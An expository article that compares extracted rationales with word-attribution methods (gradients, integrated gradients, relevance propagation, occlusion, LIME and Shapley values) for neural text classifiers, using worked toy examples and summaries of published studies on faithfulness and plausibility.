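# Explaining text classifiers: extracted rationales compared with attribution methods

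## Two ways of pointing at the words behind a decision

A text classifier assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam or not-spam for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. Modern classifiers are mostly neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples and return a label without a reason. One way to explain the label is to point at words in the input, and researchers do this in two forms. A rationale is a short selection of words from the text that should be enough for the decision. An attribution method gives every word a number for its contribution. Rationales and attributions are different claims about the classifier and can be wrong in different ways, which is easy to forget because both appear on a screen as highlighted words.

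One practical reason to explain a model's decisions is to check whether it has learned the task. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) point out in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of over 110 explanation methods, that a model can do well on a dataset without learning the task. For example, some datasets ask whether one sentence follows from another, and a model can get decent results on these from the second sentence alone. An explanation that highlights only the second sentence would reveal this shortcut.

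### From text to label

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, work through a classifier small enough to check by hand. It turns a film review into six numbers, among them a count of positive words, a count of negative words and the logarithm of the review's length. Each number x has a weight w, and the classifier adds up the products together with a constant b:

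z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + b

The sum z is the score, or logit. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it into a probability, and the classifier labels the review positive when that probability is above 0.5. The sample review calls the film hokey and its writing second-rate, but praises the cast and the music. With the weights that Jurafsky and Martin assume, its score is 0.833, which gives a 70% probability that the review is positive.

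The sum is short enough for anyone to see why the label is positive. Three positive words add 7.5, two negative words subtract 10, and the length of the review adds 2.9. Without the length term, the score would be −2.1 and the label would be negative, which few people would guess from reading the review.

A neural classifier provides no such sum. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes BERT, a widely used language model that developers adapt to classification. BERT first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 30,000. Each token becomes an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers, and twelve layers then update every vector using information from all the others. Developers add a small classifier on top and train it on labelled texts. The output is a score for each class. A further function converts the scores into probabilities,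 and the most probable class is the predicted label. The calculation uses about 100 million learned numbers, compared with seven in the hand-worked example, and nobody can find the reason for a decision by reading them.

### A mask and a list of numbers

Lyu and colleagues illustrate their survey with a two-sentence film review that a model labels positive: "This movie is great. I love it." This example can show what the two kinds of explanation look like.

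Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, write a rationale as a mask: a vector with one entry per token, 1 if the token belongs to the rationale and 0 if it does not. An attribution, in the notation of Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, is a vector a = (a₁, …, aₙ) that holds one real number for each of the n tokens. For the short review, leaving out the full stops and using invented attribution scores, they might be:

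| | This | movie | is | great | I | love | it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale mask | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attribution | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The mask amounts to a claim about a set of words: "great" and "love" together are enough for "positive". It leaves open which of them matters more, and whether either would do alone. The attribution vector ranks the words and can record evidence against the label, as the small negative score for "movie" does here, but it contains no cut-off, and nothing in it guarantees that the top two words would produce the same label by themselves. Anyone can turn the scores into a mask by keeping the highest ones. Going the other way is impossible, because the mask has no ranking in it. (Some systems blur the line with a soft mask, whose entries lie between 0 and 1.)

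Attribution scores have to come from somewhere, and two operations lie behind many of them.

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when one input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the partial derivative of the output with respect to the input. In the six-number film classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the count of positive words is that count's weight, 2.5. The sign gives the direction of the effect and the size gives its strength. In a neural network the gradient differs from one review to the next, so the software has to compute it for each review, which takes only one call to a standard routine.

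A word can't change by a tiny amount, so the tiny change has to happen in its embedding. Each token then has a list of gradients, which a method must reduce to one score. To give the intuition, Lyu and colleagues suggest that if "great" became "good" and "love" became "like", the model would probably be less confident that the review was positive.

Masking a token is cruder. It means removing the word, running the classifier again, and measuring how the probability changes. If the probability drops a lot without "great", then "great" mattered. The difficulty is how to remove the word. Carton and colleagues delete it, while other researchers replace it with a neutral word such as "OK" or a special placeholder token. BERT has such a placeholder because its initial training consists of guessing hidden words, such as "delicious" in "lunch was delicious". But Jurafsky and Martin note that the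 placeholder does not occur in the tasks developers later use the model for. Deletion can leave unnatural text, such as "This movie is. I love it." Lyu and colleagues warn that confidence may then fall because the input has become nonsense, whether or not the missing word was important.

### Where the word "rationale" comes from

The term originally referred to passages that people highlighted to help classifiers learn from fewer labelled examples. In *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) proposed that annotators, who normally record only the right answer, also highlight the passages that justified it, since they had to find those passages anyway to decide.

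The study used 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. Annotators were asked to mark words and phrases that signal whether someone should see the film. "The romance was enchanting" is one of the positive examples in the guidelines. Annotators were also told not to look for every such passage. This matters for later work because a human rationale of this kind is good evidence for the label but rarely all of it.

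One of the three authors marked 1,800 reviews, with a mean of 8.55 rationales in each. The training method then made contrast examples. It deleted one highlighted passage from a review and required the classifier to be less sure about what remained. For a positive review with features x, a contrast version v and weights w, the requirement is

w · x − w · v ≥ μ

where μ is a margin that the researchers tune, and the method can break the requirement at a cost. With 1,600 training reviews, accuracy on 200 held-out reviews rose from 88.5% to 92.2%. Rationales on only half of the training reviews already gave 91.7%.

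Zaidan and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on reviews with the rationales removed. Accuracy fell, so the rationales held much of the usable evidence. Training on the rationales alone lowered accuracy further, but that test was harsh because the classifier learned from fragments and then had to label whole reviews.

In a smaller study, four annotators averaged between 5 and 11 rationales per review, and between 76% and 91% of each person's rationales overlapped with someone else's. In one odd case, an annotator highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as a reason for a positive label, while another marked part of the same passage in support of a negative one. For three of the four, marking rationales roughly doubled the time that labelling alone took.

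In 2007, a rationale was a passage that a person highlighted for a model. Researchers later used the word for passages that a model selects as the basis of its own prediction, and human highlights became the standard against which they compared these selections.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can convince people without being true of the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process.

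In one thought experiment, a system shows a heatmap of attribution scores over the text with every prediction. The heatmap highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who work with this system do better at their task because they learn to trust the heatmaps that look sensible and ignore the rest. The explanations are useful, and they look plausible exactly when the prediction is correct, but they are completely unfaithful because none of the highlighted tokens had anything to do with any prediction.

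Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reasoned. If the explanation is convincing but false, it may be worse than no explanation. The judge cannot check this by inspection, because people who could tell by looking whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need one. Human approval and agreement with human rationales therefore measure only plausibility.

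Lyu and colleagues give an extreme example of faithfulness and one of plausibility. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Asking people which words they would rely on, and presenting their answer as the model's, would produce a perfectly plausible explanation that contains no information about the model.

Carton and colleagues tested human rationales from six datasets on trained classifiers in two ways. They kept only the highlighted text to see whether it was sufficient for the prediction, and they deleted it to see whether it was comprehensive or other evidence remained. In one fact-checking example, the claim was that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The human rationale left out the album's title, and when the classifier was given only that rationale, its probability for its original answer fell by 0.995. In another example,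 annotators marked one personal attack in a Wikipedia comment but missed a second, and deleting the marked attack lowered the probability by only 0.001. Across the datasets, human rationales often failed to preserve the prediction. In five of the six, they preserved it less well for RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, than for much simpler classifiers. A machine rationale that matches the human one perfectly may therefore still explain the classifier's decision poorly.

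The field has no formal definition of faithfulness, so researchers test for its consequences. For example, deleting the words that an explanation marks as important should change the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg argue against treating the result as a yes or no, because any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, and somebody will always find an input on which it fails. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs.

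### Explaining afterwards or choosing first

A post-hoc method takes a classifier that was trained without explanation in mind and uses a separate procedure to work out which words mattered. Most attribution methods are of this type. Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) note in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* that the main advantage of post-hoc methods is that they generally don't affect the classifier's performance. Some need only its inputs and outputs. The drawback is that the explanation is an outside estimate and may be wrong.

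A select-then-predict model selects words as part of making its decision. Its generator takes the whole text and produces a mask, and its predictor chooses the label using only the tokens that the mask keeps. For the short film review, the predictor would receive only "great" and "love". The omitted words therefore cannot have influenced the predictor directly, a guarantee that no post-hoc method can offer.

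This guarantee is narrower than it sounds. The generator had access to the full review, and the mask does not explain why the generator kept those two words. If the predictor is a large neural network, how it uses "great" and "love" is as obscure as before. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against taking a model's built-in interpretability on trust, and argue that it has to pass the same tests as a post-hoc explanation.

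A rationale can also be chosen after the classifier has made its decision, so the distinction between rationales and attributions doesn't quite match the distinction between choosing words first and explaining afterwards. For example, the five highest-scoring words of a post-hoc attribution form a rationale that the classifier never had to rely on.

### A classifier for "not good"

The effect of one word on a decision can depend on another. Jurafsky and Martin give a handwritten rule that labels a text positive if it contains "love", unless "don't" comes before it. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that using a heatmap as an explanation assumes that the parts of the input contribute independently, an assumption that fits such rules poorly. Sun similarly notes that single-token scores cannot show that two words matter because of each other.

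A toy classifier with two words is enough to show the effect. For a review that may contain "not" and "good", let n be 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and let g do the same for "good". The score for the class "negative" is

s(n, g) = n − 2g + 3ng

which gives four possible values:

| Words present | n | g | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "not" only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
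| "good" only | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

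## Importance scores for words: gradients, relevance and deletion

When a review contains both "not" and "good", the toy classifier's score for "negative" is 2. An attribution method divides the credit for that score between the two words. The usual methods produce two different divisions, both arithmetically correct, with "good" counting for the label in one and against it in the other.

### The first word heatmaps

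Word heatmaps came from image recognition. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels of a photograph and displayed it as a saliency map. *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas, 2014) did much the same for film reviews. Its network builds a vector for each sentence from the embeddings of its words, then a vector for the whole review from the sentence vectors, so both words and sentences can have scores.

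The method rests on a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curved function with a straight one that matches it at a single point. If f is the output and x is the input, then for a nearby input x′

f(x′) ≈ f(x) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)

The right-hand side is a weighted sum, like the score of the six-number film classifier, and the gradients are its weights. To get them, the software runs the classifier once (a forward pass) and then works back from the output to the input (a backward pass). Denil and colleagues used an unusual output, the loss (a measure of a network's error during training), calculated as if the right answer were the opposite of the network's prediction.

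They then ranked the sentences in the 25,000 test reviews by saliency, kept the top ones and gave them to a separate, simpler classifier trained on full reviews. Its accuracy was 83.04% on full reviews and 82.84% when at most a fifth of the sentences remained. With randomly chosen sentences it was 73.20%, and with only the first and last sentence of each review it was 68.62%. The selected sentences clearly contained most of the evidence about the label. It is less clear whether the network itself had relied on them, since the test used a different classifier.

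In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) computed gradients of the class score instead of the loss. They displayed each word as a row of coloured cells, one for the absolute gradient in each of the 60 dimensions of its embedding. They compared three networks that process a sentence word by word: a simple recurrent network and two versions of the LSTM, which uses gates to control what information it carries forward. For "I hate the movie", the row for "hate" stood out in all three.

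For "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simple network's heatmap emphasised only the second clause, yet the network correctly classified the sentence as very negative. Given only "though the plot is interesting", it classified the text as positive with high confidence. The first clause must therefore have outweighed the second, despite its lower saliency. Li and colleagues suggested that first derivatives may approximate such nonlinear functions too roughly.

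### One score per word

There are several ways to reduce a word's list of gradients to one score. Suppose that a word's embedding is (2, −1) and the gradient with respect to it is (0.5, 1.5):

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Norm (length) of the gradient | √(0.5² + 1.5²) | 1.58 |
| Sum of the gradient | 0.5 + 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 × 2 + 1.5 × (−1) | −0.5 |

The norm measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the word's embedding. It can't be negative, so it can't identify evidence against a label. The plain sum has a sign, but the sign means little because the sum ignores the embedding's values. Summing makes more sense when the number for each dimension is already a contribution, as in two of the methods below. Gradient times input multiplies each dimension's gradient by the embedding's value, then adds the products. By the Taylor expansion, this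 estimates how much the output would fall if zeros replaced the word's embedding. Denil and colleagues also used this product, but dropped the sign.

Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, give an example where the sign of a score matters. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", a language model predicts "are". The plural "companies" supports that verb, while the singular "U.S." and "Europe" count against it and should have negative scores. Ding and Koehn tested three networks on four datasets, checking whether the highest-scoring noun matched the number or gender that the network had predicted. When they averaged the gradients over noisy copies of the input (SmoothGrad), gradient times input, which keeps the sign, beat the norm in all twelve combinations, for example by 84% to 59% with one network on newspaper text. With plain gradients,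 the norm did better in eight of the twelve, so keeping the sign does not guarantee a better explanation.

In the toy classifier, each word is a single number and there is nothing to combine. The gradients are

∂s/∂n = 1 + 3g and ∂s/∂g = −2 + 3n

Since n and g are both 1, gradient times input gives "not" an importance score of 4 and "good" a score of 1. These add up to 5, although the classifier's score is 2.

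### Integrated gradients

A word that matters a great deal can also have a small gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, illustrates this with the function f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the curve is almost flat at x = 1, where the gradient is only 0.034. In the same way, a word that has made a classifier almost certain can have a score close to zero.

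The remedy in Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is to collect gradients all the way from a baseline input x′, which represents the absence of information, to the actual input x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here F is the classifier's output. In practice, the software blends the baseline and the input in a series of proportions α, calculates the gradient for each blend, averages the gradients and multiplies the average by the difference between input and baseline. For text, the baseline can be all-zero embeddings, and each word's score is the sum of the results over its embedding dimensions. Sundararajan and colleagues say this takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations. In the one-input example, the method returns exactly 0.993.

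Integrated gradients has a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The scores add up to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because the small changes along the path add up to the total change. If the computed scores don't add up to this difference, the computation used too few steps.

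Completeness fixes only the total of the scores. A curved path between the same two points would give the same total but could divide it differently among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred the straight line partly because it gives equal scores to two inputs that play identical roles and have identical values. They presented it as the only single path that always does so. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It offers four new sets of conditions, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods.

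For the toy classifier, the natural baseline is an empty review. Along the straight line, n and g both equal α, so the gradients are 1 + 3α for "not" and −2 + 3α for "good". Their averages between α = 0 and α = 1 are

- "not": 1 + 3 × ½ = 2.5
- "good": −2 + 3 × ½ = −0.5

This time the scores add up to 2. The gradient for "good" is negative over the first two-thirds of the path, where there is too little "not" to reverse its meaning, and positive over the last third. Gradient times input uses only the gradient at the final point.

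### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, also divides up the whole score, but it needs only one forward and one backward pass. It starts with the score for a class and distributes it down through the network, layer by layer. Suppose neuron j receives values xᵢ from n neurons below it, with weights wᵢⱼ and a constant bⱼ. The contribution of neuron i is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ + bⱼ/n, and its share of the relevance Rⱼ is

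Rᵢ₍from j₎ = (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ) × Rⱼ

If two neurons contribute 2 and 1 to a neuron with relevance 6, their shares are 4 and 2. Each neuron then adds up the shares it receives from the layer above. The total relevance is therefore the same in every layer (the conservation rule), and the relevances of the inputs add up to the class score. A small extra term keeps the denominator of each share away from zero.

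Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) extended LRP from images to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*. They used 20Newsgroups, a collection of posts on twenty topics, with 11,314 posts for training and 7,532 for testing. Their classifier was a convolutional network with 800 filters that slide along the text, each covering two neighbouring words at a time. It classified 80.19% of the test posts correctly. The paper compares LRP with sensitivity analysis, which here scores a word by the squared norm of its gradient.

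An experiment compared LRP with sensitivity analysis by deleting words, which meant setting their embeddings to zero, and tracking the network's accuracy. It used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words. In the posts that the network had classified correctly, the highest-scoring words were deleted first. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP. It fell clearly more slowly with sensitivity analysis, but still faster than with random deletion.

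They then scored the words in the misclassified posts for the true topic and deleted the lowest-scoring words first. Accuracy rose when the scores came from LRP, so the words with negative relevance had been evidence against the true topic. Deleting the words that sensitivity analysis scored lowest had less effect than deleting words at random. Sensitivity analysis uses squared gradients, so its lowest scores go to words that hardly matter rather than words that count against the topic.

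It's unclear how much of this success is due to the propagation rule. Sensitivity analysis gives scores without signs, which put it at a disadvantage in the second experiment. Gradient times input gives signed scores and would have been a stronger baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that the basic form of LRP gives exactly the same scores as gradient times input in one common kind of network, if the network has no constants b.

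*What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), a longer study, repeated the deletions with three networks, whose filters covered one, two or three words, and removed up to 50 words per post. It also removed the words that most strongly supported the wrong topic from misclassified posts. Deletions guided by LRP had the largest effect throughout.

The longer study also compared the networks with a linear classifier based on word counts, which was about as accurate, at 80.10%. The best network's heatmaps concentrated on topical words, while the linear classifier's sometimes highlighted "the", "is" and "of". To measure the difference, Arras and colleagues used LRP scores to weight the words of each post, combined them into one vector and tested how well a further classifier could recover the topic from it. Accuracy was 80.8% with the network's scores and 79.8% with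 the linear classifier's. They called this "explanatory power", which overstates what it measures. For a linear classifier, LRP multiplies each input by its weight and adds an equal share of the constant, so the scores account for the decision exactly. If "the" has a high score, the classifier did use "the", so the linear classifier's heatmaps looked less sensible because it relied on less sensible words.

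LRP depends on how a network is built, so the formula for the toy classifier isn't enough to apply it. Here are two networks that produce the right score for all four possible reviews, where ReLU is a standard function that turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves others unchanged:

- s = n − 2g + 3 × ReLU(n + g − 1)
- s = n + g − 3 × ReLU(g − n)

When both words are present, the hidden unit in the first network has a relevance of 3, which the words share equally. "Not" gets 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 and "good" gets −2 + 1.5 = −0.5, as with integrated gradients. In the second network, the hidden unit is 0 and adds no relevance, so each word gets 1.

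Sundararajan and colleagues object to LRP on similar grounds. They argue that two networks with equal outputs for all inputs should have equal attributions, even if they are built differently. The two toy networks don't quite meet that condition because their outputs differ for fractional inputs, but such inputs don't occur in actual reviews.

### Deleting words, one at a time or in groups

Deletion requires no gradients and no access to the inside of the classifier. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) covered parts of an image to see which ones affected the classification. The same idea, called occlusion, gives word i the score

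φᵢ = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Deletion requires n + 1 forward passes for a text of n words. In the toy example, removing "not" lowers the score from 2 to −2, so "not" gets 4. Removing "good" lowers it from 2 to 1, so "good" gets 1. These numbers match gradient times input only because the toy score changes linearly with each word when the other stays fixed. In a neural network, the two methods would usually give different numbers.

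Occlusion can also miss important words. Suppose a review contains "great" and "love", and either word alone would be enough for the classifier's full score. Deleting one doesn't change the score while the other is still there, so both get an importance score of 0.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, deletes words in random groups. It runs the classifier on each shortened text and fits a simple model to the results:

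g(z) = φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ

Here z is the mask of the words still present, and the coefficients φᵢ are the attributions. The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

where x_z is the shortened text, π(z) gives more weight to texts that resemble the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the simple model simple. The cost is one forward pass per sampled text.

The weights π(z) can change the sign of a word's score even when the classifier stays the same. The toy review has only four versions, so LIME can use them all. With equal weights and no penalty, the fit gives 2.5 for "not" and −0.5 for "good". With weights of 1 for the full review, 0.5 for each single-word version and 0.1 for the empty review, the fit gives 3.4 for "not" and 0.4 for "good".

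Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a payoff among players. Imagine adding the words to an empty text one by one, in random order. A word's Shapley value is the average change in the score when that word arrives. If v(S) is the score with only the words in S present, then

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where S runs over all sets of words that exclude i, and |S| is the number of words in S. There are two possible orders in the toy example:

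| Order | Change from "not" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 1 | 1 |
| "good", then "not" | 4 | −2 |
| Average | 2.5 | −0.5 |

Calculating Shapley values exactly for n words takes 2ⁿ forward passes, which is more than a million for 20 words. Software therefore samples the orders in which words are deleted, or uses KernelSHAP, which is LIME with no penalty and a particular choice of weights. When KernelSHAP uses all possible deletions, it gives the exact Shapley values.

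Shapley values and integrated gradients agree on the toy classifier, but they can differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3 and the baseline is 0, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is always the smaller one along the path from the baseline. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer over the other seems "somewhat subjective".

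The costs for a text of n words are:

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | 1 | 1 |
| LRP | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, K steps | K | K |
| Occlusion | n + 1 | 0 |
| LIME, M samples | M | 0 |
| Shapley values, M sampled orders | about M × n | 0 |
| Shapley values, exact | 2ⁿ | 0 |

### Is "good" evidence for "negative" or against it?

The methods disagree because they divide the interaction term in s = n − 2g + 3ng differently. By itself, "not" adds 1 and "good" subtracts 2, but together they add another 3. Gradient times input and occlusion credit the full 3 to each word, so "not" gets 1 + 3 = 4 and "good" gets −2 + 3 = 1. This counts the 3 twice, which makes their total 3 too high. Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each word half, so "not" gets 2.5 and "good" gets −0.5. The second LRP network gives all of it to "good".

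Each method's score for "good" measures a different effect. Occlusion compares the full review with "not" alone, and adding "good" to "not" makes the review more negative. The Shapley value also includes the case where "good" comes first and makes an empty review look positive. This effect is larger than the first, so the average of the two is below zero. The integrated gradient is the word's share of the change when both words are introduced gradually and together, starting from an empty review.

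Even a single method can produce both signs. If integrated gradients starts from a review that already contains "not", only "good" changes along the path, so "good" gets 1 and "not" gets 0. Sarpong and Commey show the same effect with the function x₁x₂, where one baseline gives each input ½ and another gives everything to the second input. They trace such differences to five choices behind every attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, which baseline to use, which path to follow, how to alter the input, and what quantity to conserve. In their view, a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the classifier only if both methods are based on the same choices.

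This is a practical problem because a reader who sees only coloured words can't tell what the colours measure. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The choice of method also affects any rationale made from the scores. Keeping every word with a positive score would select both "not" and "good" under occlusion, but only "not" under Shapley values. Both selections happen to preserve the label here, with scores of 2 and 1.

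Some methods avoid the limits of single-word scores by also scoring pairs of words. One is Integrated Hessians, an extension of integrated gradients. For the toy review, three numbers would describe the classifier completely: 1 for "not", −2 for "good" and 3 for the pair. The drawback is the number of pairs, which reaches 79,800 for a post of 400 words.

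## Why explanation methods for text came after those for images

Saliency maps, relevance propagation and occlusion all began as ways to explain image classifiers, and researchers later adapted them to text. A recent example is *What You Read is What You Classify* (February 2026), in which Berman, Merritt and colleagues rebuilt a 2022 image explainer for sequences of tokens. The changes they had to make show why text is harder, and their results show that a mask can mean something different on tokens than on pixels.

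### The original explainer for photographs

In *What You See is What You Classify*, Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues (2022) trained a second network, the explainer, to explain an image classifier whose weights stay frozen. For each photograph, the explainer produces one soft mask per class, with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Multiplying the photograph by a mask leaves pixels unchanged where the value is 1, blackens them where it is 0 and darkens them in between.

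During training, the software merges the masks for all classes that are present in the photograph into a target mask m, and the masks for all absent classes into a non-target mask n. The complement, 1 − m, reveals exactly what m hides. The explainer then learns by minimising a loss with four terms:

L = L_c + λ_e L_e + λ_a L_a + λ_tv L_tv

The λs are weights that the researchers choose. The terms are:

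- Classification loss, L_c. This is low when the frozen classifier still gives the right labels for the masked photograph.
- Entropy loss, L_e. The classifier also receives the complement, and this term is (1/C) Σ p̃ log p̃, where p̃ are the resulting probabilities for the C classes. It is lowest when all classes are equally probable, so it penalises a mask that leaves useful evidence outside.
- Area loss, L_a. A mask that hides nothing would do well on both L_c and L_e, so this term adds the average values of m and n. It also adds a penalty if the mask for a class in the photograph covers less than a set minimum or more than a set maximum.
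- Smoothness loss, L_tv. This adds up the differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours solid regions over speckles.

The masks preserved most of the classifiers' performance. On a dataset with twenty object types, the F-score (a combined measure of missed objects and false alarms) fell from 74.2% to 72.8% for one classifier and from 78.2% to 73.2% for another. Stalder and colleagues used slightly different decision thresholds for the masked photographs, however. The masks could also reveal shortcuts the classifiers had learned. In one example, the mask for "train" included the tracks, probably because most training photographs of trains show tracks.

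Stalder and colleagues describe their masks as "effectively binary" because the values change sharply at the edge of an object. In one test they made the masks fully binary at nine different cut-offs and averaged the results. The classifier's probability for "dog" fell only slightly, from 58.0% on the full photographs to 57.6% on the masked ones, but its probability for "cat" fell from 72.8% to 60.6%.

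### Why the mask multiplies embeddings

A mask value of 0.25 can darken a pixel, but token indices can't be scaled this way. If "apple" is entry 812 in the vocabulary, a quarter of 812 is 203, the entry for an unrelated token. Restricting the mask to 0 and 1 would avoid this problem but make the explainer difficult to train, because a small change in its weights would usually leave every token unchanged, so there would be no gradient to learn from.

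Berman and colleagues therefore multiply every number in the token's embedding by the same mask value, so a mask of 0.25 turns (2, −1) into (0.5, −0.25). The vector becomes shorter but keeps its direction. In their example, "apple" has less influence on the result but does not turn into "orange". The influence may not shrink in proportion to the mask, because many transformers rescale token vectors inside their layers.

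The loss has the same four terms, with a line of tokens in place of a grid of pixels. For a mask over Z tokens, the smoothness term is

(1/Z) Σᵢ |m[i] − m[i+1]|

plus the same sum for n. A mask of 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 has a value of 1/6 here, while 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 has 5/6, so the training favours unbroken passages.

Berman and colleagues also had to fix a problem with the entropy loss, which makes sense only if an empty input gives roughly equal probabilities for all classes. With their classifier it didn't, because the classifier averages the transformer's output over all tokens, including blank ones. They solved this by applying the mask a second time, to the transformer's output just before the averaging.

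### What happened when the masks were rounded

The test used DNA, not prose. The classifier was a version of the Nucleotide Transformer, a language model for genomes with 50 million parameters. Given 1,500 letters of DNA, it predicts which of 4 superkingdoms, 55 phyla and 1,878 genera the sequence comes from. Six letters form one token, so a sequence has 250 tokens. Berman and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which gives rare classes as much weight as common ones, on 103,638 test sequences:

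| Input to the classifier | Superkingdom | Phylum | Genus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full sequence | 99.05% | 97.39% | 71.67% |
| Soft mask | 98.39% | 95.51% | 69.88% |
| Complement of the soft mask | 46.70% | 28.21% | 5.71% |
| Mask rounded to 0 or 1 | 76.42% | 52.6% | 40.86% |
| Complement of the rounded mask | 44.85% | 26.20% | 4.92% |
| Kept passages, classified separately | 69.98% | 49.92% | 36.32% |
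| Removed passages, classified separately | 47.13% | 31.68% | 9.58% |

The soft masks reduced performance by less than two percentage points at every level. Rounding the same masks reduced it by a further 22 points for superkingdom, 43 for phylum and 29 for genus. Rounding restores every token with a value above 0.5 to full strength and erases the rest, about a third of all tokens. If the soft mask had been a selection, with the dimmed tokens having no effect, erasing them would have changed little.

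The brightly marked tokens are not a rationale in the sense of a sufficient set of words, because the classifier also receives part of the other tokens. A token with a mask value of 0.4 still passes 40% of its embedding to the classifier, even though the explainer appears to have rejected it, and few mask values reach zero. A soft mask is therefore closer to a list of importance scores than to a selection, and the accuracy achieved with it does not show how accurate the classifier would be with the highlighted tokens alone.

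Blanks in the middle of a sequence may have caused some of the drop, since they could disrupt the classifier even if the missing tokens didn't matter. Berman and colleagues checked this by cutting out the kept passages, classifying each one separately and averaging the results. Accuracy was slightly lower than with the rounded masks, so the blanks are probably not the main problem. The check isn't conclusive, because the kept passages averaged only 51 tokens and the classifier had learned from sequences of 250.

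The masks did better than their complements, which shows that they found useful evidence. But the rounded masks kept two-thirds of the tokens and their complements only one-third, so the masks would probably have done better even if the explainer had chosen tokens at random. The comparison includes no random masks of the same size. The complements also did far better than guessing, which would give 25% for superkingdom and under 2% for phylum. The average mask value varied with position in the sequence, probably because of how the data had been prepared, so the explainer may have partly learned where evidence tends to be.

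Berman and colleagues write that the method "can easily be generalized to text", but leave this to future work. Their experiment on DNA shows that an explainer can learn masks over embeddings. But people can't read a highlighted stretch of DNA and judge whether it makes sense, and DNA has no obvious counterpart to negation, as in "not good". It is still an open question whether the masks would help anyone understand a classifier of film reviews.

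### What makes text harder

Explanation methods for images are hard to apply to text because text is discrete. A pixel can have any brightness between two others, but no word lies at every point between "good" and "great". Harbecke (2021) argued in *Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* that gradient methods lack a proper theoretical justification for language, because a gradient describes tiny changes that no real text can undergo. *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models* (2020) reported that importance scores end up on the dimensions of an embedding, and that no theory explained how to map them back to words. These problems did not delay researchers for long, since Denil and colleagues were scoring words with gradients a year after the first saliency maps for photographs.

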